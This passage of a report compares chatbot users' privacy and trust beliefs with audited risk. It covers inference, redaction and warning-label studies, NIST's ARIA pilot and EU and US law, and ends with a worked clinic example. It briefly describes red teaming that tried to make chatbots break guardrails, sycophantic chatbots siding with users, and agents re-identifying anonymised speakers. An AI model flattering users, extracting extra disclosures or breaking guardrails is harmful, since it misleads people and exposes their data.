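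On average, participants spotted the inferable attribute in 48 per cent of comments, compared with the 40 per cent expected from choosing at random among the five possible answers. They did best on location and relationship status, with more than 60 per cent right, and worst on occupation, with 21 per cent. Eight per cent of participants spotted the attribute in all four comments, compared with about 3 per cent expected from guessing, so a few people seem to have had some skill. Fourteen per cent spotted it in none, close to the 13 per cent expected from guessing.

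Like HAT-Lab's detection rate, this score rewards people who suspect everything. The researchers therefore calculated a second one, which gives half the marks for spotting the inferable attribute and half for ruling out the other seven:

Weighted score = ½ × (1 if the inferable attribute is spotted, otherwise 0) + ½ × (attributes correctly ruled out / 7)

Someone who identifies the right attribute and rules out three of the other seven scores ½ × (1 + 3/7), or 0.71. The average score was 0.58. The paper compares this with 0.40 for guessing, which is low because a neutral answer always counts as wrong. Answering "likely" to everything would score 0.50, as would answering "unlikely" to everything, and the average was only modestly better than that.

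Participants missed many inferences that a model could make and expected many that it couldn't. For one pairing of comment type and attribute, 57 per cent of answers were false alarms. Telling these users only that "AI can infer more than you think" would correct the first error and probably worsen the second.

The researchers then revealed the inferable attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Of these rewrites, 28 per cent prevented the inference. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded with 50 per cent. Rescriber, a tool for removing explicit personal details, succeeded with 24 per cent when it replaced words with placeholders and 12 per cent when it replaced them with more general ones. The Rescriber figures count only comments in which the tool found something to change.

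Successful rewrites removed the clue. One participant hid their exact qualification by changing "MBA" to "my degree". In a comment about the ghost of the Munich Residenz, ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and a model could still work out the city. One participant hid the city better by writing "the local ghost story spot" and changing the monarch to a man.

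| Strategy | Rewrites that used it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing or replacing words | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Making a detail more general | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

Nearly all of these success rates are far above the overall 28 per cent because the researchers picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for this analysis of 124 rewrites. The table can therefore show that paraphrasing works worse than the alternatives, but not how often any strategy works in general. The figure for ambiguity comes from only 14 rewrites.

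The study probably makes people look more alert than they are in daily life, since their task was to look for clues. It may also make them look less careful, because the comments were about somebody else.

### Whether a worry can be wrong

A user's privacy concern score is not an estimate of risk, so an audit cannot contradict it. Two people who both know that a company's staff read one chat in 10,000 can disagree about whether that is tolerable without either being mistaken. High concern alongside low measured risk therefore does not show that users worry too much.

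This objection applies to concern itself but not to the beliefs behind it. Chou and colleagues asked people whether bots' access to data raised their privacy concerns, then described what bots can access and asked again. Agreement rose from 64.3 to 73.2 per cent. Some of the increase may have come from the researchers drawing attention to the subject, but at least some people's concern seems to have depended on a false belief. Perceived risk combines belief and concern, because users can be wrong about how likely a harm is, while how bad it would be is largely for them to judge.

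Chou and colleagues also asked what bots should be able to read. About 42 per cent of people chose only the messages a bot needs for its work, and 14.5 per cent chose all messages. If someone knows that a bot reads every message and thinks it should not, they disagree with the app's design rather than misunderstand it, and more information about the design will not change their view.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had a language model draw conclusions about 18 ChatGPT users from their chat histories, and each user rated about 12 of these conclusions. Users considered 166 of the 215 conclusions accurate, but rated 23 of the accurate ones as not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Another 22 conclusions were inaccurate and made users uncomfortable,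 including one that mistook a detail in a job advertisement for a fact about the applicant. Users were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the conclusions (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers using the same conclusions (2.58).

A survey can separate users' factual beliefs from their value judgments by first asking what they believe happens, then telling them what the audit found, and then asking whether they find that practice acceptable. The answers fall into four groups.

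| | Accepts the actual practice | Objects to the actual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the truth | No gap | Disagreement about values |
| Believed something false | Error of fact only | Both |

If the survey asks whether a data practice is acceptable before it explains how the data is actually handled, people will judge the practice they imagine. They may then accept or object to a flow of data that doesn't exist.

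### What experts may get wrong

Judging users' perceptions against those of experts assumes that the experts are right. Chou and colleagues mistakenly told participants that bots on Discord can read all messages. A bot needs Discord's approval to read messages that don't mention it or contain one of its commands. They discovered and reported the mistake, and excluded Discord users from their figures on privacy concern.

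The 41.7 per cent figure also depends on which answers count as correct. On Discord and Telegram, a bot's access varies with its settings or approval, and the breakdown by app suggests that the researchers accepted either of two answers there. If they had accepted only "all messages", the figure would have been about 37 per cent. Both ways of scoring are reasonable, which makes the statement a poor test of knowledge.

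The answer key in *Beyond PII* is debatable too. Participants were supposed to recognize that a model could infer from the comment "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" that the writer was single. The writer in the dataset is single, but many married people also have trouble with laundry. A participant who answered "unlikely" may have underestimated the model, or may only have noticed that the inference relies on a stereotype.

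Experts can also test the wrong things. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of the risks users report with major chatbots, found that the most prominent complaints are about basic performance failures, not the subtler ethical issues that technical papers often stress. If specialists choose all the statements, the score may leave out beliefs that users act on every day.

A correct answer can also go out of date. For example, the statement about deletion after 30 days stopped being true for many ChatGPT users when a court ordered OpenAI to keep their chats. An evaluator should therefore date every entry in the answer key, note the evidence for it, and have a second person check it without seeing the first person's answers. If well-informed users keep giving the same "wrong" answer, the evaluator should recheck the key before concluding that they are mistaken.

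## Finding what changes perception and choosing a remedy

Once an evaluator knows where users are wrong, the product team has to decide what to change. For any feature, such as a logo, a warning or a storage rule, the team can ask whether it changes what users perceive and whether it changes the actual risk. The table sorts some features by the answers.

| | Changes the actual risk | Leaves the actual risk alone |
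|---|---|---|
| Changes perception | Sympathetic tone; an agent's access to sensitive details; a panel that offers to disguise details before the user sends them | A university's logo; a banner warning that the chatbot flatters people |
| Leaves perception alone | A tool that suggests privacy edits; a shorter storage period that nobody announces | The label "This chatbot is AI, not human"; help text that nobody opens |

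The actual risk depends on what people type as well as on what the company does, so a change in tone can raise it without any change in data handling. A sympathetic tone can worsen overtrust by making people feel safer while they disclose more, which increases the actual risk.

### Personalisation and the feeling of control

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, ran an experiment with 450 US adults. An agent spoke for each of them in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip. Participants had first supplied real personal details, including some they did not want the others in the chat to know. The researchers varied two things, which made nine groups of about 50:

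- The agent could use all the details, only those the participant did not mind sharing, or none.
- The agent asked before every message, asked only when software detected something sensitive, or never asked.

The table shows estimated differences, in points on the questionnaire scales, from an agent that knew everything and asked every time.

| Change to the agent | Privacy concern | Trust |
|---|---|---|
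| It had no access to the sensitive details | −1.39 | +0.88 |
| It had no personal details at all | −2.07 | +0.97 |
| It asked only when software detected something sensitive | −0.79 | +0.49 |
| It never asked | No clear change | No clear change |

Users unexpectedly felt more in control with the agent in the third row, even though it knew all the same secrets and let them check fewer messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people. But the detection software missed 61 of roughly 377 leaks in the study's messages. At that rate, an agent that relies on it would send about one leak in six without asking.

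The paper also reports that selective requests helped people recognise leaks. Among users of agents with full access, 68 per cent recognised them when the agent asked selectively, 62 per cent when it always asked and 58 per cent when it never asked. With 50 people in each group, these figures represent 34, 31 and 29 people, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that selective requests reduce concern, but weak evidence that they improve oversight. Withholding the sensitive details from the agent also reduced concern, and that reduction was justified because the agent could not reveal them.

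### What empathy leads people to assume

For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 US adults who had experienced a chatbot as empathic. Almost all of them considered this empathy a programmed imitation, but almost all also said they had told the chatbot more because of it, especially when it seemed to understand their situation in depth. Reminding such people that a chatbot has no feelings would only repeat what they already believe.

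A few participants (five at most) assumed that an empathic chatbot protected their data better. One reasoned that people who build a chatbot for emotional support would make users' security a high priority. Kwesi and colleagues had suspected something similar in their interviews about mental health. Most of Cao and colleagues' participants took no steps to protect their privacy. But when a chatbot failed at a task and then offered sympathy, some people felt manipulated and wanted to tell it less.

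These are people's own accounts, and the researchers recruited only people who had noticed empathy. The randomised experiment by Zhan and colleagues is better evidence of cause. In it, a sympathetic chatbot collected far more personal information than an ordinary one.

### Explanations can reassure without informing

Explaining how a system works seems the fairest way to correct a false belief. *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2023) tested explanations on 1,290 UK owners of voice assistants. Everyone read a basic description of an invented assistant, and most also read details about its reliability, privacy, security or a combination of these. Participants then rated their concerns from 1 to 7.

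Seymour and Such conclude that privacy explanations relieved privacy concerns, while explanations about reliability made people trust the assistant less. People who had read about reliability were 0.66 points more concerned about the likelihood of a privacy breach than people who had read about privacy. However, the paper lists no significant difference between the privacy group and people who read only the basic description, so the privacy details may not have reduced anyone's concern. The reliability finding has somewhat more support, because people who read about both reliability and security rated their confidence in the assistant's competence 0.53 points lower than those who read only the basic description. This is unsurprising, because the reliability text described accidental recordings and mistaken orders.

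Seymour and colleagues cite evidence that even wrong explanations increase people's trust in conversational AI. A team that tests an explanation should therefore show some people a text of the same length with no useful information. If trust rises as much in that group, people are reacting to being given an explanation rather than to its content.

### Warnings that stay on the screen

A permanent warning label is easy to add, and lawmakers have proposed such labels for chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some people saw no label, and the rest saw one of the three in a banner above the chat. The table shows how the groups with labels differed from the group without one, in standard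 deviations.

| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Belief that they were in the right | Intention to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI | No detectable change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may also agree with you when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| This can also harm relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two stronger banners reduced trust slightly, but none of the changes in the last two columns was distinguishable from zero. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may give "a false sense of protection". However, their data do not rule out a small benefit. For the stronger banners, the plausible range for the effect on people's belief that they were right extends to about −0.20, which is larger in size than the 0.15 they had set as the smallest effect worth having.

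A privacy warning might work better than a warning about flattery, because it can ask for something simple, such as leaving out a name. A team that measured only trust would have called these banners a success. Asking people whether a warning affected them is not much better than measuring only trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated how much disclaimers influenced them at 3.25 out of 5 on average, yet they generally trusted the advice whichever disclaimer they saw.

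### Notices at the moment of disclosure

If a notice appears when someone presses "send", they can still change the message. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues gave ten computer science students a panel that worked this way. Students could replace each detail it flagged with a label, a vaguer version or an invented value.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), by the same researchers, describes what the students learned. At least a week before the first session, all ten wrote that they could protect sensitive information by leaving it out. Most still ignored privacy until the panel appeared, so they lacked a reminder and an easy method. Only three had mentioned disguising individual details at that point, but all ten did at least a week after the last session.

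The students learned much less about why information is sensitive. The panel included questions and answers on this, but only two students opened them and only one read any. A one-sentence explanation beside each flagged detail would probably reach more people.

Two students sometimes found the panel's repeated interruptions tedious, particularly when they did not consider a detail sensitive. Three initially thought the panel had already disguised whatever it flagged. This mistake could lead someone to send a real phone number, so the panel should state how many details are still visible. With ten students and no comparison group, the study is more useful for finding such faults than for estimating how well notices work.

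### Tools that find and remove personal details

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) tested an editing tool on a larger sample. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely, a second could also accept suggestions for removing or blurring personal details, and a third could not edit it.

| | Free editing | Editing with suggestions |
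|---|---|---|
| Change in personal details | 2.6% more | 41.2% fewer |
| People who reduced their personal details | 22.6% | 71.2% |

People who edited without suggestions mostly fixed typing errors or added explanations, some of which revealed more. The suggestions did not noticeably reduce the quality of the answers. With suggestions, the quarter of participants who had disclosed the most removed the smallest share of their personal details. They began with about 13 each and removed 36 per cent, which left eight or nine.

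All the groups felt similarly in control of their privacy, although only one group had removed many details. A survey that measured only perceived control would not have detected the tool's benefit.

The tool could not protect anyone from the chatbot's provider, because people edited their text only after the interview. The chatbot and the software that looked for personal details both ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's computers had already processed the original text. A tool for ordinary chatbot users should check each message before it is sent, ideally on the user's own device.

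Removing names and addresses leaves other clues to a person's identity. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), Li, Wen and Li tested several methods of removing personal information on 53 interview transcripts from which an AI agent with web search had already identified the speaker. Three other agents then tried to identify the speakers from the edited transcripts.

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 |
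|---|---|
| Standard software that replaces names, dates and similar details | 26 to 40 |
| An earlier method in which a language model rewrites the text | 10 to 12 |
| The researchers' new method, which also looks for unusual clues | 0 to 7 |

The new method kept between 72 and 76 per cent of the information the researchers wanted to preserve. The table covers only hard cases, the 53 out of 1,250 that an agent could identify, so it does not show that half of all redacted chats are identifiable. Still, removing names offers little protection to someone with an unusual job or life story. Writing style can also help identify a person. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examined services that pass on messages without the sender's account or network address, and found that tools for rewriting the text made a negligible difference to whether a provider could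 recognise the author.

Users may also worry that removing personal details will make the answer worse. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this generally does some harm to performance, and that replacing a name with a consistent substitute works better than deleting it. *Redakto* (2026), which presents a redaction tool, reports that redacted legal and medical texts remained about as useful as the originals. In *SPILLage* (2026), removing personal information that was irrelevant to the task even raised shopping agents' success rate by up to 17.9 percentage points.

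These results are compatible because the effect on the advice depends on which details the user leaves out. The woman who asks a chatbot about a lump can leave out her name and her clinic without getting worse advice, but she may get worse advice if she doesn't mention that her mother had cancer at 41.

### Estimates of how identifiable a text is

A tool can estimate how many people fit all the details a user discloses, instead of flagging single details. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* gives the example of a woman in the United States, who is one of about 170 million. If she adds that she plays tennis, she is one of about 11 million, and each further detail reduces the number.

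Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, showed 44 Reddit users comic strips in which someone received an estimate of their risk of being identified before posting about a sensitive subject. Each participant wrote what would happen next in three strips, which produced 132 responses. In 98 of them, the character became more aware of the risk, and in 63 of those the character became anxious or distressed. Eleven described characters who wondered whether to post at all. In 79 of the 132, the character avoided being identified.

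The wording of an estimate can mislead people. One participant imagined a character's relief at reading that the details matched "only 1 in every 20 people worldwide". The tool's estimate was that only 20 people in the world fit the description, which is alarming. But as written, the phrase describes about 400 million people, so relief was a reasonable response to a badly written sentence. "About 20 people in the world fit this description" would be much harder to misread.

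Participants wrote about invented characters, so the figures show what people expect from such a tool, not what it would do. Reddit posts also differ from chats. A provider that has the user's name on the account does not need to deduce it, so the estimate matters mainly when the text may reach someone else, for example through a public link or a published dataset. Krsek and colleagues recommend explaining how the tool calculated the estimate and suggesting changes that reduce the risk while keeping the message's point. An estimate without a suggested change may only frighten people.

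### Inform users or remove the risk by default

All the remedies so far require users to notice something and act on it, whereas defaults also protect users who do neither. King and colleagues recommend that companies train on chats only if users agree, and that they filter personal details out of chats by default. Companies already follow the first recommendation for business customers.

The argument for informing users is that people want different things. Some like a chatbot that remembers them, and some are happy to contribute to training. Users also know things no default can take into account, such as whether a detail matters to their question. Zou found that nearly all users of AI assistants had privacy concerns, and that lack of knowledge kept them from acting more than lack of concern did. If ignorance is the obstacle, telling people how to protect themselves looks like the obvious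 remedy.

But people who have the knowledge often don't use it. The ten students knew they could leave out sensitive information, but most still sent it. Kwesi and colleagues found that participants advised others to read privacy policies and adjust their settings but rarely did so themselves. Half had not changed basic privacy settings, including some they said would make them more comfortable. Kwesi and colleagues conclude that education can raise awareness but cannot solve the problem alone.

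Defaults have drawbacks too. Automatic deletion, which a few of Cao and colleagues' participants wanted, would upset the companion app users whose main fear was losing their conversations. A default can also go unnoticed, and people who distrust the system will then still distrust it. Apple has tried to address this with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Apple promises never to store users' data, to use it only for the request, and to let outsiders verify both promises. If the verification works, the design reduces the risk and gives people a good reason to believe that it does.

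A compromise is software that applies preferences the user has set in advance. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, discussed this with 11 experts and 26 potential users, whose acceptance depended partly on who would provide the assistant and how the law would regulate it. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that this approach can work, since withholding the details people had marked reduced exposure and concern. However, someone still has to choose default settings for people who never set their own.

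On balance, the evidence favours protective defaults when users cannot see a risk and gain little from the practice that creates it, such as human review of their chats for purposes other than safety. Informing users is the better remedy when the decision depends on something only they know. A user can judge whether to mention her mother's cancer, but she should not have to find and switch off a tracker first.

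### A rule for overtrust

When users believe that a system is safer than it is, the best remedy is usually to make their belief true. The team can work through these steps in order:

1. Remove the risk by default if users can still do what they came to do, and let those who want the riskier option choose it.
2. If that is impossible, interrupt users while they can still act, and offer a specific action such as hiding a phone number.
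3. Use general notices for whatever risk remains.
4. Check whether people's exposure has fallen, for example by counting the personal details they send. More worry alone does not count as success.

When a company changes its practices, it also changes which users are wrong. In the invented case with 200 users, 60 wrongly believed that no staff could read their chats, 70 correctly believed that some could, and 70 did not know. If the company then ended all staff access, the 60 would become right without learning anything, but the 70 who had been right would be wrongly alarmed about access that no longer exists. Their error is much safer than the original one, and an announcement may correct it.

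### A rule for undertrust

When users believe a system is more dangerous than it is, the team should first check that the audit supports the lower estimate of risk, then find out whether users have the facts wrong or dislike the actual practice. If they dislike the practice, the company can change it or accept their refusal.

If the facts are the problem, users need evidence that would be hard to produce if the reassuring claim were false. One participant in Cao and colleagues' study said he would feel much more confident if an independent body had verified that a company deletes temporary chats as promised. The message should also be narrow enough to support a single belief, such as "An independent auditor confirmed that we erase deleted chats within 30 days." A broad message like "Your privacy matters to us" may encourage many beliefs, some of them false.

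The team should therefore measure other beliefs as well as the one it wants to correct. In the invented case, 45 per cent of users wrongly doubted that deletion worked, and 30 per cent wrongly thought that staff could not read their chats. Suppose a reassuring campaign cuts the first figure to 25 per cent but raises the second to 45 per cent. With the original weights of 1 for deletion and 2 for staff access, the total weighted error rises from 1.05 (0.45 + 2 × 0.30) to 1.15 (0.25 + 2 × 0.45). By this measure, users are worse informed overall, even though fewer of them wrongly doubt that deletion works.

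### Why a higher trust score may not be an improvement

Wadhwa et al. (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, argue that a chatbot for community health workers should be judged by whether it improves calibration, meaning that workers follow its advice when it is correct and resist it when it is wrong.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the team then makes its tone warmer without changing the answers.

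| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users accept | 60 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All answers that users accept | 65 | 88 |
| Answers that users judge correctly | 75 | 72 |

A trust questionnaire would probably show a clear improvement, since users accept far more of what the chatbot tells them. But they now judge slightly fewer answers correctly, and they act on 18 wrong answers instead of 5. In health care, the harm from those 13 extra mistakes could easily outweigh the benefit of the 10 extra right answers.

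## Putting the comparison into a deployment evaluation

An organisation deciding whether to release a chatbot needs to know how the system behaves and what its users believe about it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, collected both kinds of evidence in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots.

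### How the ARIA pilot worked

NIST used three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the chatbot had to do | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Release of private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Fit recipes to a person's diet and allergies | Worse answers for some groups of people |
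| Pathfinder | Plan a trip using correct facts | False statements made with confidence |

NIST does not run evaluations with personal data, so it uses facts about fictional characters instead (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*). A chatbot that withholds a plot twist may still leak a patient's address. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, planned to check in each round how well these substitutes represent the real risks.

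Every application went through three levels of testing:

- In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed script. The Meal Planner script asked for 4 July hamburgers and hot dogs, then for versions to suit a vegetarian, someone with nut allergies and someone with coeliac disease.
- In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules, for example by revealing a spoiler.
- In field testing, people used it to find out about a series, a meal or a trip of their own choice, and stopped when they had what they needed.

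Trained annotators then read the conversations. NIST did not tell them which level a conversation came from, though an attack is often easy to recognise. They judged whether the answers were relevant and up to date, and whether the application had violated a guardrail, a rule about what it must share or withhold. Withholding harmless information also counted as a violation, so an application could not pass by refusing everything.

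NIST (2025) lists 630 definite judgements about guardrails and another 111 in which annotators could not tell whether there was a violation. Annotators found a violation in 29 per cent of the definite judgements. In a smaller set labelled "calibrated", which probably means that annotators had first aligned their standards, they found one in 18 per cent (49 of 267).

Field testers filled in a questionnaire after each task. They rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and reported whether the application had revealed spoilers, ignored their diet or given them false travel information. They also rated their trust in it and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked and whether it was obvious when one did.

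### How measurement trees combine the scores

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, combined these answers in measurement trees, diagrams in which each score summarises the scores below it. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, with 10 as the highest risk. For each level of testing, they averaged one score from the annotators' answers and another from the testers'. The overall score was the highest of the three level scores.

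| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing: annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Readers cannot use these scores to rank the applications, because each column covers a different application doing a different task. The pilot also included no estimate of uncertainty, which must be large with only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

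The Meal Planner's overall score comes entirely from model testing, while field testers thought the application was fairly good. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems, that the application may have handled scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real use. The published scores for individual questions support the last two explanations. Annotators answered the same five questions about both kinds of conversation, and their scores averaged 6.30 for the scripted conversations and 2.84 for the field tests, so most of the difference comes from the conversations rather than from who judged them.

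The TV Spoilers result is more worrying. Annotators scored guardrail violations in the field tests at 3.26, but the field testers' score for whether the application had revealed spoilers was 0.0, the lowest possible. The two questions differ slightly, because annotators also counted cases where the application withheld harmless information. But testers may well have missed some spoilers, since people who have not seen an episode cannot always tell that a detail comes from it.

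The overall score of 4.29 does not reflect this disagreement. The field testers' score was the median across five questions. Three of those questions scored 5.00, so the median would have been 5.00 whatever the testers had answered about spoilers.

### Why the gap needs its own line

Even a simple average can conceal a disagreement between experts and users. Suppose both groups rate the same risk from 0 to 10.

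| Experts | Users | Average | Maximum | Experts minus users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 | −6 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 | +6 |

All three systems average 5, but they need different decisions. Users fear the system in the second row, which experts consider fairly safe, and feel safe with the one in the third, which experts consider dangerous. Taking the maximum separates the first row from the others but still doesn't distinguish undertrust from overtrust. A release report should therefore give the expert score and the user score, and their difference only where both groups judged the same thing.

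An organisation must also decide for itself what result is good enough. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues state that NIST does not set thresholds, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not meant for certification or oversight.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale use of health data is one of the regulation's examples. The assessment must cover what the organisation will do with the data, whether this is necessary and proportionate, what the risks are and how the organisation will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

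Article 35(9) also requires the organisation to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate". This is the nearest the GDPR comes to requiring a study of perceptions, but an organisation can ask a patients' association for its opinion without finding out whether patients understand the system.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The duty falls on the provider, which can include an organisation that has a chatbot built and offers it under its own name. Houthoff's *AI Act* gives December 2027 as the new deadline for the rules on high-risk systems, but lawmakers did not postpone the disclosure duty. The duty does not apply if the use of AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", in the wording Pinsent Masons quotes.

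The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret that exception narrowly. They are not binding, but in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, the law firm William Fry expects them to shape enforcement, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the guidelines, widespread awareness of chatbots does not prove that people recognise one when they meet it. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the notice must appear at first contact and that "I am a digital assistant" is too vague.

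Evaluators can establish in a field test whether people recognise a chatbot by asking them afterwards what they were talking to. But a patient can know that she is writing to software and still believe that a nurse will read her message, so complying with the duty to disclose the chatbot does not make her other beliefs accurate.

Under its 1983 policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC considers the overall impression, so an accurate sentence in the terms of service may not make up for a misleading one on the screen. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, and a claim can be deceptive even if only a significant minority of reasonable consumers misunderstand it. If a company aims a product at a particular group, such as patients,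 the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

A survey of users' beliefs can become legal evidence. The FTC mostly lacks authority over non-profits, so a charity that runs a clinic would have to look mainly at state law.

### What frameworks and standards add

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to document how much risk they will tolerate, decide explicitly whether to release a system, and collect feedback from users afterwards, but it does not set numerical limits for that risk. NIST has since published more practical guidance, including a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), still a draft in August, describes a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own goals.

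Some standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also help. ISO 9241-11, on usability, defines the context of use as the users, goals, tasks, resources and surroundings together, so young volunteers testing a chatbot at a desk are in a different context from a worried patient using one on a phone at night. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify that an organisation meets those requirements, but the certificate does not show that anyone understands a particular chatbot.

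### A clinic's chatbot: claims, audit and release conditions

Suppose a clinic in Ireland wants a chatbot, run by an outside supplier, to book and change appointments for its 40,000 patients. Patients can type the reason for their visit, so the chatbot will handle health data on a large scale, and the clinic begins a data protection impact assessment. As part of the assessment, the clinic interviews 15 patients and chooses three of their beliefs to test.

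| Statement for patients | Audit | What a patient who is wrong might do |
|---|---|---|
| A member of staff will see my message within an hour. | False: staff read messages the next working morning | Wait for a reply to an urgent message |
| The chatbot can see my medical record. | False: it sees only the calendar | Not mention a pregnancy before an X-ray |
| The supplier deletes my messages after 30 days. | True: the contract requires it, and a check of marked test messages confirmed it | Hide the reason for the visit |

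The auditor also records what the browser sends in 30 sessions and finds that an analytics company receives the typed reasons. The clinic removes the analytics tool, and the auditor repeats the sessions to confirm that the company no longer receives them.

Security testers then try 300 times to see or change another patient's appointment, and fail every time. The true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as about 1 per cent, because when *n* independent attempts all fail, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n* (with 95 per cent confidence). This limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

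Before any patient uses the chatbot, the medical director signs these release conditions:

1. Typed messages reach nobody except the clinic and its supplier.
2. None of the 300 attempts gives access to another patient's appointment.
3. At most 15 of 240 patients wrongly believe that staff will see a message within an hour.
4. At most 48 of the 240 wrongly believe that the chatbot can see their medical record.
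5. If more than 60 of the 240 wrongly doubt that the supplier deletes messages, the clinic improves its explanation but does not delay the release.

There is no minimum trust score, because a high score could rest on false beliefs.

The third condition comes from an estimate of harm. The clinic expects 20,000 conversations a year and thinks about 1 in 200 of them, or 100, will mention something urgent. If 10 per cent of those patients expected a quick reply, about ten a year might wait when they should phone. The director decides the clinic could not defend more than that, so the test has to show that the true share is below 10 per cent.

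This is also why the clinic needs 240 people. If the true share of mistaken patients were exactly 10 per cent, a sample of 240 would contain 15 or fewer of them only about 3 per cent of the time, so an unsafe chatbot is unlikely to pass by luck. If the true share were 5 per cent, the chatbot would pass about 85 per cent of the time. With 60 people, the clinic could allow only one mistaken patient to keep an unsafe chatbot's chance of passing below 5 per cent, and a chatbot with a true share of 5 per cent would then fail about 80 per cent of the time.

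The clinic draws the 240 at random from its patient list and offers help with travel, so that the sample is not limited to patients who can easily attend. The result will apply to its patients as a whole. To apply the third condition separately to patients over 70, the clinic would need about 240 patients in that age group.

### The field test, the fix and the retest

Each patient books appointments for people described on cards, one of whom has chest pain on a Friday evening. The clinic uses invented cases because nobody should test a chatbot with a real emergency. Afterwards, patients mark each of the three statements "true", "false" or "don't know".

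| Result, out of 240 patients | First test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly believe staff will see a message within an hour | 67 | 11 |
| Wrongly believe the chatbot can see their medical record | 36 | 31 |
| Wrongly doubt that the supplier deletes messages | 50 | 53 |
| Made every booking correctly | 233 | 230 |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

In the first test, the chatbot books appointments well and patients trust it, but it fails the third condition because 67 patients, or 28 per cent, expect staff to see a message within an hour. A clinic that looked only at booking and trust would release it.

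The clinic interviews 12 of the 67. Most mention the chatbot's reply to a typed message: "Thanks, I've passed this on to the team." The sentence is accurate, but they took it to mean that someone was reading their message at that moment.

Making the belief true would mean paying staff to read messages at night, which the clinic cannot afford. The clinic instead replaces the text box with a list of common reasons for a visit. Patients who still want to type a message see a notice first: "Staff will read this on Monday at 9 am. If it can't wait, phone us now." A button beside the notice makes the call.

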